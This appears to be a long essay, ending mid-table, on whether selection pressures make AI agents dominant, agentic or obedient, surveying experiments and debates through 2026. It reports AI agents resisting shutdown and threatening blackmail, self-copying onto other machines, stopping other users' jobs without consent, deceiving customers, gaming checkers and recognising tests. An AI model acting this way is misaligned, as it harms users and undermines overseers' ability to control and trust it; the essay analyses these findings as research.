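The best-known experiment on domestication began in the Soviet Union in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. According to a 1999 account by his colleague Lyudmila Trut, experimenters repeatedly tested how young foxes reacted to people and usually let no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. Foxes in the tamest class whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. This class made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% by the time Trut was writing.

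About 19 in 20 male foxes left no offspring, so competition was as severe as in many wild populations, yet it produced friendliness towards people. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes remained hostile. Both results support Boudry and Friederich's claim that the outcome depends on what the breeder selects for.

The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect. A fox's reaction to a hand was very close to the trait Belyaev wanted, and the fox didn't know that its reaction would decide whether it bred. A capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only for that reason. The test may also differ greatly from the job, and good behaviour in a short trial doesn't guarantee good behaviour over months of unsupervised work.

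The tame foxes also took initiative, approaching people and competing for their attention. Shepherds have bred border collies that obey a whistle and still work out for themselves how to move a flock. A breeder can select for obedience without selecting against agency, so a domesticated AI could be highly agentic.

### The 2026 dispute in PNAS

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the term covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem"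 scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

According to an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, such AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Steels found the potential speed of this evolution deeply alarming. Boudry and Friederich had cited much the same features as reasons to consider AI evolution less Darwinian. Both points can be correct, because deliberate design speeds up change but also gives the designer more influence over its direction.

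Müller and his co-authors recommended absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry agreed that self-replicating AI would be dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he called it strange that people who worry about AI pay so little attention to evolution, since natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions. But he disagreed with Müller and his co-authors about how close the danger is. In a comment published in PNAS in July, he argued that AI was still domesticated and that they had overstated the threat.

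Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding could go wrong even under human control. Developers of increasingly complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out. A standard statistical rule implies that a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Over 100 million uses, that rate would mean about 30,000 failures.

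Boudry responded that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. This shows that breeding can work when breeders don't understand the mechanism, but not that it is safe. *The Selfish Machine?* itself mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. AI systems pose a further risk that crops do not, because they could copy themselves onto other computers.

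Müller and colleagues cited two studies as evidence that the threat was near. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to. In the other, language models exploited weaknesses in other machines to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone is not enough for natural selection, which also needs inherited variation. Boudry and Friederich had pointed out that most computer viruses copy themselves without such variation.

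### What would count as evidence?

The two sides set different standards of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They consider the ability to self-replicate already enough to justify regulation. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, citing the air pollution that resulted from opposition to nuclear power. Yet he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree less in practice than the tone of the exchange suggests.

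To persuade Boudry that selfish AI is evolving, someone would have to show that a system's behaviour affects how widely it spreads and that its successors inherit that behaviour. In their argument about deception, Boudry and Friederich add that selfishness would have to build up over many generations despite developers' efforts to remove it. A single model that lies in a test would not meet this standard. Boudry considers such lies only the appearance of deception, because a deployed language model has nothing to gain from them.

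He supports this with an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler also notes that many AI products consist of specialised models that start up for a brief task and have no lasting identity.

Drexler's second observation is a good reason to expect low coherence in such products. His first is less reassuring than it seems, because animals' genes also outlast their bodies. A worker ant has no offspring, but selection on the genes it shares with the queen has shaped it to defend the nest to the death. Selection among training procedures could similarly shape how temporary AI systems behave.

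Boudry also argues that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. But it can depend on how people feel about the model, and he and Friederich count consumer preferences among the selection pressures on AI. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o, and after they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The model's manner was enough to bring this about, whether or not the model wanted it. But one episode is far from evolution over many generations, and OpenAI remained in control throughout.

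In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want to make the dispute easier to settle by measurement. They argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until they can reproducibly tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. Such an assessment would examine both what the model can do and the whole system around it, including how agents copy and change.

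### Training agents against each other

Competition can shape AI through selection between products. Developers can also build competition into training, which Ngo thought might produce either a drive for influence or altruism.

In a 2019 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither team earned anything for using the objects. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

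After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps away first. Later, the seekers found a quirk in the simulation that let them ride on top of a box and jump into a shelter, so the hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

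As each team improved, the other faced a harder problem, much as early humans did according to the scheming hypothesis. The agents began without tool use, teamwork or simple planning and developed all three by competing. They competed in one short game at a time, so the experiment gives no reason to expect ambitions on a larger scale.

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied rank more directly in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents to play Chicken. The agents met in random pairs, saw only which opponent they were facing, and chose either "hawk" or "dove". The table shows the reward for each combination of moves.

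| Agent's move | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0 | −2 |
| Hawk | 5 | −10 |

If an opponent plays hawk with probability q, playing hawk earns 5 − 15q on average and playing dove earns −2q, so hawk is better only when q is below 5/13, or about 38%. If one agent plays hawk more often early in training, its opponent learns to yield, which further raises the first agent's average payoff from hawk. A small chance difference can thus lead to a stable pattern in which one agent always yields.

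The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, so the rules of the game did not determine which agent ranked highest. Only 17 of these hierarchies contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The rest were straight pecking orders, which make up only about 2% of the possible patterns among six agents. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to recognise their opponents, dominance relationships weakened.

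Hierarchies could even persist when new agents replaced old ones. When the researchers placed two experienced agents among four untrained ones, the newcomers' relationships with one another typically matched those of the original population in 80% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These agents show dominance in the anthropologists' sense, because subordinates yield to avoid a harmful clash. But their training never rewards rank for its own sake, and they have almost no agency, since they learn only which of two moves to make against each of five opponents. AI systems in competition could therefore form steep hierarchies without a dominance drive or long-term plans, so a hierarchy among AI agents would be poor evidence that any of them was ambitious.

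### Selection among language models

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up Lewontin's conditions among language models. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers took the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors, rewrote them, and gave them to a new agent that replaced the bankrupt one.

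In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right only 37% of the time and lost an average of 215 units per round. In another market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or word fragment) of output cost one unit. A third setting, used for comparison, had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random in each round. They ran each setting ten times.

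| What cost money | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round | Original 20 lineages surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Nothing | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

Charging for tokens almost destroyed the agents' accuracy, although nobody meant to reward wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to do long multiplication, so instructions that saved money, such as "You are a silent calculator", also made it less accurate. Selection for one trait changed another linked to it. The rise in accuracy in the first market is slightly harder to interpret, because accuracy also tended to rise when nothing was at stake. The model that rewrote the instructions may have tended to make them more careful anyway.

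The agents did not know the rules of the market, received no feedback and had no memory, so none could have schemed to survive. This supports Hendrycks's claim that behaviour can look selfish without any selfish intention. It also fits Boudry and Friederich's claim that the outcome depends on the selection criteria, since a change in prices turned careful agents into useless ones. Because the researchers designed the selection, the experiment shows what can happen in a market, not how often it happens.

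Pilgrim and colleagues also review studies of more strategic behaviour. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a game of giving over ten generations, with the best-performing half of each generation surviving to advise the next. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions while bidding for contracts, and the agents came to win more work by misrepresenting their abilities. The same kind of pressure can therefore lead to generosity or dishonesty, depending on the model and on which behaviour succeeds.

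El and Zou (2025) went further by training the models themselves to win over simulated audiences. In a sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14%. Companies in such a market would probably regard the training as a success, even though it would harm their customers.

Finished models can also behave badly towards one another without any further selection. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce. In one set of 25 scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers used agents to run jobs overnight on a shared budget that could not cover every job. With Claude Opus 5, the group achieved 30% of the best possible value when each researcher had a separate agent, compared with 64% when one agent served everyone. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

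To get what they needed, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run depending on the model. Agents running on Sonnet 5 did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario. An operator who kept whichever agents produced the most would therefore tend to select for interference, although users whose jobs were stopped or cut back would object.

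Passivity was also a problem. In groups of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In groups of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. An agent that contributes nothing is hardly seeking dominance, but its owner would have good reason to replace it with a more assertive one. Paliskara and colleagues instead added a lead agent to direct the others, which improved results for the Claude teams at every size.

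### Obedience, agency or both?

Boudry and Friederich argue from the history of technology that competition need not favour dangerous products. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode standards. Regulation and liability helped in both industries.

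They admit that AI will be harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. AI also differs from air travel in who suffers when something goes wrong. Passengers choose an airline knowing that they will be on the plane, but a company that buys a sales agent may profit when the agent deceives someone else, as in El and Zou's experiment. Its customers may not find out. Market pressure therefore favours obedience to the buyer more reliably than good treatment of everyone else.

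Buyers also have strong reasons to want agency. An agent that can run a project for a month is worth more than one that needs new instructions every hour, and running a project for that long requires it to plan, adapt and remain coherent. Boudry describes current AI systems as sitting impassively until someone asks them for something, which is fair for a chatbot but less so for an agent with a standing job. Competition directly rewards developers for making agents less passive.

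Selection can increase obedience and agency together, as it did in sheepdogs, but selection for obedience may weaken while selection for agency continues. Owners can easily see whether an agent finished its work, but they have to check whether it respected their wishes along the way, and Hendrycks expects them to check less as months pass without a problem. This could happen even while people still decide which agents to copy.

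Market selection therefore weakens the prediction that AGIs will be less agentic than humans more than it weakens the prediction that they will lack a dominance drive. Few buyers would pay for an agent that wanted rank for its own sake, and most would get rid of one that tried to outrank them. But a business that wants to beat its rivals might choose agents because they gather resources on its behalf.

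Both sides of the dispute also suggest using AI to restrain AI. Hendrycks sees promise in coalitions of cooperative agents that stop selfish ones from exploiting others, modelled on the reverse dominance hierarchies Boehm described among foragers. Boudry thinks people will need docile AIs to hunt down any that go feral. An AI that could track and defeat a self-copying rival would have to be very capable and persistent, so this plan would give developers one more reason to select for both agency and obedience.

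## 2025 and 2026: what trained agents are good and bad at

Ngo argued in 2020 and 2021 that the first AGIs would be much better at understanding the world than at acting in it. He expected skill at mathematics to come early, skill at long practical projects to come late, and self-awareness to stay weak unless training selected for it. There is now a good deal of evidence on these points, but it comes from systems that differ from the question-answering ones he mainly had in mind.

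### From answering questions to finishing jobs

GPT-3 learned almost entirely by predicting text. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", which it had also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure case of training by reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model fresh from pretraining and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without giving it worked examples to copy. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to check its own work and drop approaches that were failing. In Ngo's terms, the reward had produced some planning and flexibility within a single problem.

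Developers apply the same method to practical jobs. A coding agent reads files, runs programs, looks at the errors and tries again. It earns its reward only if the finished code passes a set of tests. This kind of training lies between the bounded tasks and the open-ended training that Ngo distinguished in 2021. If agency appears when training selects for it, as he claimed, these agents should have more of it than GPT-3 did.

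### The proofs of 2026

Progress in mathematics has been even faster than Ngo's argument suggested. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

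Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, and that by the end Claude had far surpassed him. So Claude supplied most of the mathematical skill, but a person chose the problem and some of the directions.

OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture a month earlier. Roughly, the 1991 conjecture is that a wave can be extremely concentrated only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much more spread out than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the following day, and the key step was a new auxiliary equation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026).

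These results needed more than pattern recognition. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI reasoning model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who said people had missed the answer because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, extend his construction into a distant branch of number theory, and know that branch well. Bloom credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" as well as broad knowledge. Patience of this kind is part of planning, even when the plan is carried out only on paper.

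When Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that a superhuman theorem-prover might need little agency, he had a specialised program in mind. The systems built since are closer to general-purpose workers. An OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a general reasoning model, and the reinforcement learning system behind it also helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours without stopping (The Decoder, *OpenAI's math gold*). The use of one training system for both proving theorems and doing tasks on a computer fits Yudkowsky's picture of the red and blue cars better than Ngo's picture of separate skills.

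Understanding AI reports that after Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He had been much more relaxed about such a proof in 2021. The same article also raises the opposite possibility, that such skill barely carries over beyond mathematics and code, so a model could settle a 167-year-old problem and still struggle to plan a wedding.

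### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of practical skill comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and find or estimate how long each takes a human expert. They fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

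Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, shows growth in the length of tasks AI models can do, measured by how long the tasks take a programmer. The length was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

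This sequence partly supports Ngo. GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person but could work usefully for only a few minutes, which is the gap between understanding and action that he described. However, he also suggested that a question-answering AI would find practical tasks about as hard to learn as chimpanzees find science. Developers increased the horizon 180-fold in three years, which is far more progress than anyone has made in teaching science to chimpanzees.

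The shape of the curve is as informative as the horizon. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's 50% horizon is h, METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In early 2026 METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two figures make b about 2/3. A 40-hour task would then succeed about 31% of the time. For 99% reliability, the curve would allow only tasks of about 44 seconds, although METR has too few short tasks to measure that directly.

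Shulman suggested in 2021 that long projects fail because small errors pile up at a steady rate. If so, a model with the same 12-hour horizon would reach 80% success at nearly 4 hours and would finish a 40-hour task only 10% of the time. Real models do worse than this on short tasks and better on long ones. METR gives part of the reason. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its own horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length, so these models don't fail simply because they lose coherence over time.

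On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's estimates of how long a task AI can finish, using longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task AI can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

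These numbers are less reliable than they look. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Metavert notes that in the earlier set, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, often a sign that the model had satisfied the checker without doing the job. Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

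### The same agents at work

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. The first two rows of the table show its results. The other two are rough estimates that come from fitting a METR-style curve to those results, treating each band of task lengths as a single length near its middle.

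| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The agents came to manage much longer jobs, but their reliability on short ones barely improved. The figures in the bottom row are extrapolations, well below the lengths of the tasks they are based on. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for October after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He puts Google's figure at about 9 minutes, and calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 33 to 41 times as long.

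A person who can finish half of all two-hour jobs unaided does not usually fail one in five fifteen-minute jobs, as these agents do. This unreliability also matters for long-term plans of any kind, including plans to gain power. A plan of twenty linked steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works about 1% of the time unless the agent notices and repairs its failures.

Context explains part of the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, while an employee draws on months of conversations and half-remembered decisions. The type of work also matters. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, gave six models real tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2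 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Running a shop

Running a business tests coherence more directly, because it involves a large number of easy decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees, ordered stock by email and set prices.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed badly in some runs. Typically, an agent misread a delivery date, concluded that something had gone badly wrong and never recovered. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and told the FBI that the continuing $2 fee was a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's memory filled up, so forgetting was probably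 not the main cause.

Later models stayed coherent for longer. Andon Labs' second version of the test covers a full year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000. The company estimates that a good strategy would earn around $63,000, so staying coherent for a year is no longer the main obstacle. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, an unappealing example of consequentialism in Ngo's sense.

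Agents had more trouble with real customers than with simulated ones. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model was good at finding unusual products, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. When someone questioned giving a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, it agreed and announced that discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days.

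The shop mostly stopped losing money later that year, with newer models, better record-keeping and a rule that the agent check costs before quoting a price. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested a version in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away its stock and used forged board documents to strip a second agent, the acting chief executive, of its authority. The newsroom shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

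The evolutionary argument predicts failures like these. People descend from ancestors who had to deal with cheats and rivals, and a shopkeeper who believed every forged document would soon go out of business. But Anthropic's simpler explanation is that it had trained the model to be helpful and the model was too accommodating. If so, the weakness comes from what developers selected for, as Heylighen would expect, and different training could remove it. The unpaid refund suggests that different instructions may partly correct it.

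### Keeping to a goal

An agent can also fail by gradually drifting from its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading firm, then pressured them with competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens. All the models drifted to some degree, and more so as the record of their past actions grew and they began to copy its patterns.

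In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon and colleagues tested newer models at the same firm, and most held to their goals even under deliberate pressure. But when the researchers gave a model the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the model often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The models tended to adopt the aims in the record they were given, unlike an ambitious person taking over a failing project, who usually brings their own. One might expect this of systems that first learned to continue text.

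Drift is different from lack of effort. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked how fully models use the abilities they have. One of their tasks was to build a tall tower from blocks whose heights the model could measure only imprecisely. They tested the component skills separately, worked out how well a model with those skills ought to do, and compared that with what it did:

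goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its skills allow − random result)

Suppose random stacking gives a tower of 10 units, a model's skills would allow 30, and it builds one of 25. The model has achieved 15 of the 20 possible units of improvement over random stacking, so its score is 0.75. Most models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 1, partly because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only moderately. The models tested are now old, but this is still the most direct evidence for Ngo's central idea, since it shows that systems can have skills they don't fully use.

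Agents that go wrong may be pursuing the wrong goal or just failing to reach the right one. *The Hot Mess of AI*, an Anthropic study by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), ran models repeatedly on the same questions and split their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part that repeats every time, as when an archer always hits to the left. Variance is the scatter between attempts. The study defines incoherence as variance divided by total error.

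Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better or slightly worse. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion depends on a ratio, which can be misleading because it can rise even when both kinds of error fall. If a model's bias falls from 30 to 4 and its variance from 10 to 6, its incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. A highly capable agent's errors could therefore count as "incoherent" just because it makes so few. Most of the tests also had right answers that the models were trying to reach, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that had acquired a different goal and was good at pursuing it.

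### Working without instructions

In Ngo's account, more agentic systems would choose what to do as well as how to do it. A puzzle test called ARC-AGI-3 measures a small version of this by putting an agent into an unfamiliar game with no instructions, so it must work out both the rules and the aim. People solve essentially all the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than a typical human tester on 96% of levels, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

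That score came from a setup that let the model keep its private reasoning between moves. When the testers wiped the reasoning after every move, the same model scored 62.7%. Much of a model's apparent flexibility therefore depends on the memory that people build around it. OpenAI has been adding more of this memory. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes on requirements and failed attempts through long coding sessions.

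Research is a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which aims are worth pursuing. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents have cut the time its researchers need to test experimental tools from several days to one. But the agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and they need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

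METR's November update supports this. METR asked models to design new evaluations that its staff could use, and the staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. There was some improvement, as METR rated the best attempt, from Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR found that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, but people there still direct the research and use models largely as assistants (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

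This pattern looks like Ngo's prediction, but his reason for it does not fit well. He relied on Moravec's paradox, which contrasts recent human skills with ancient ones. Judging a philosophical argument and choosing a research topic are about as recent as proving a theorem, but models are much worse at them. Exploring an unknown place to find what is worth having is an ancient skill, and in ARC-AGI-3 Astra does it more efficiently than people.

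Whether a computer can check success quickly is a better guide to what agents do well. Newsroom America argues that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, where such checks are possible, and is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. On this account, current agents are weak where developers don't know how to write good rewards. Those weaknesses would shrink if developers found a good way to score judgement, regardless of what humans evolved to do.

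Some passivity is also deliberate. According to Digitalic, OpenAI trained Astra to ask focused questions and wait for an answer before important decisions. Pausing for approval lowers a model's score on initiative, but most users would want it to pause.

### Recognising a test

Ngo's prediction about self-awareness has fared worse. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested one piece of self-knowledge in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

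Models also sometimes say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had done this in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor.

Developers train models to know some facts about themselves, such as their name and maker, so a chatbot's statement that it is an AI proves little. But developers don't want models to recognize tests, since that makes the tests less trustworthy. This skill seems to have come from general knowledge of what tests look like and a great deal of training on artificial tasks. Yudkowsky expected something close to this when he said self-modelling could arise from training in which it was only slightly useful.

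However, models' knowledge of themselves is patchy. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model's network and asked whether the model noticed anything odd. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The Claude that ran Anthropic's shop once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

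### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction from 2020 or 2021 | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo: mathematics comes before executive work | Proofs of famous conjectures, but shops that customers can easily fool | Held |
| Ngo: superhuman theorem-proving, programming and much research precede AGI | Strong in mathematics and code, weak in research judgement | Held for mathematics, partly for the rest |
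| Ngo: question-answerers would find practical tasks as hard as chimpanzees find science | From 4-minute to 12-hour tasks in three years | Failed |
| Ngo: self-modelling stays weak unless training selects for it | Models often recognise tests, which nobody trained them to do | Mostly failed |
| Ngo: an AI trained on tasks of hours or days loses coherence after a week or a month | Collapses in early business tests, fewer later | Not properly tested |
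| Yudkowsky: coherence could extend a hundredfold beyond training | The same tests | Not properly tested |
| Ngo: a question-answerer could surpass human knowledge with none of the six traits | Developers added training on long tasks first | Never tested |
| Ngo: Einstein-level science is easier to build than an equal skill at taking over the world | Evidence on only the first half | Never tested |

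The two predictions about coherence would be easy to settle if AI companies published how long their training tasks are. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether an agent that stays coherent for a simulated year has extended a skill it learned on short tasks or was trained on long ones.

Scale, the trait that matters most for long-term ambition, has hardly been tested. In every test above, the goal came from the prompt and ended with the task. A well-known thought experiment imagines a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Something like this has now been tried, and Claude's proof took six weeks and some guidance from a mathematician. But Claude never had access to resources on that scale, so this is weak evidence that its goals would stay modest if it did.

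Political skill is the other large gap. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks involve no other agents, as partners or rivals. So the measure people cite most often as evidence of growing AI autonomy leaves out bargaining, alliances and deception, the skills that competition for rank most plausibly sharpened in humans. The newsroom experiment suggests that an agent of late 2025 was poor at these skills, but it is very weak evidence because it involved only one shop, which a few journalists were trying to break.

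## 2025 and 2026: whether trained agents seek power or resist being stopped

Since 2025, AI agents have disabled shutdown scripts, threatened to blackmail people and broken into another company's computers. An AI that wanted power might do all of these things, but at least four explanations could account for them.

An agent with a dominance drive would want power for its own sake. It would resist shutdown because it would have no power while off, and it would gather influence even when its task didn't require any.

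Instrumental convergence predicts that agents would seek *power as a means* to their goals, and the theorems about shutdown describe this in idealised agents. Such an agent would resist being stopped only when stopping would interfere with something it was trying to achieve.

*Imitation* is based on the idea that models play characters they learned from text. If so, an agent would resist when its situation resembled a story in which a threatened machine or an ambitious employee fights back.

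If training rewards a model for finishing tasks whatever gets in the way, the model may treat a shutdown notice or a security barrier as another obstacle. This *overzealous task completion* is a habit, and it doesn't require the model to work out that power is useful.

| Explanation | Once the task is finished | After a clear order to put shutdown first | Where the behaviour should be most common |
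|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance drive | Still resists shutdown | Still resists | Wherever there is power to gain |
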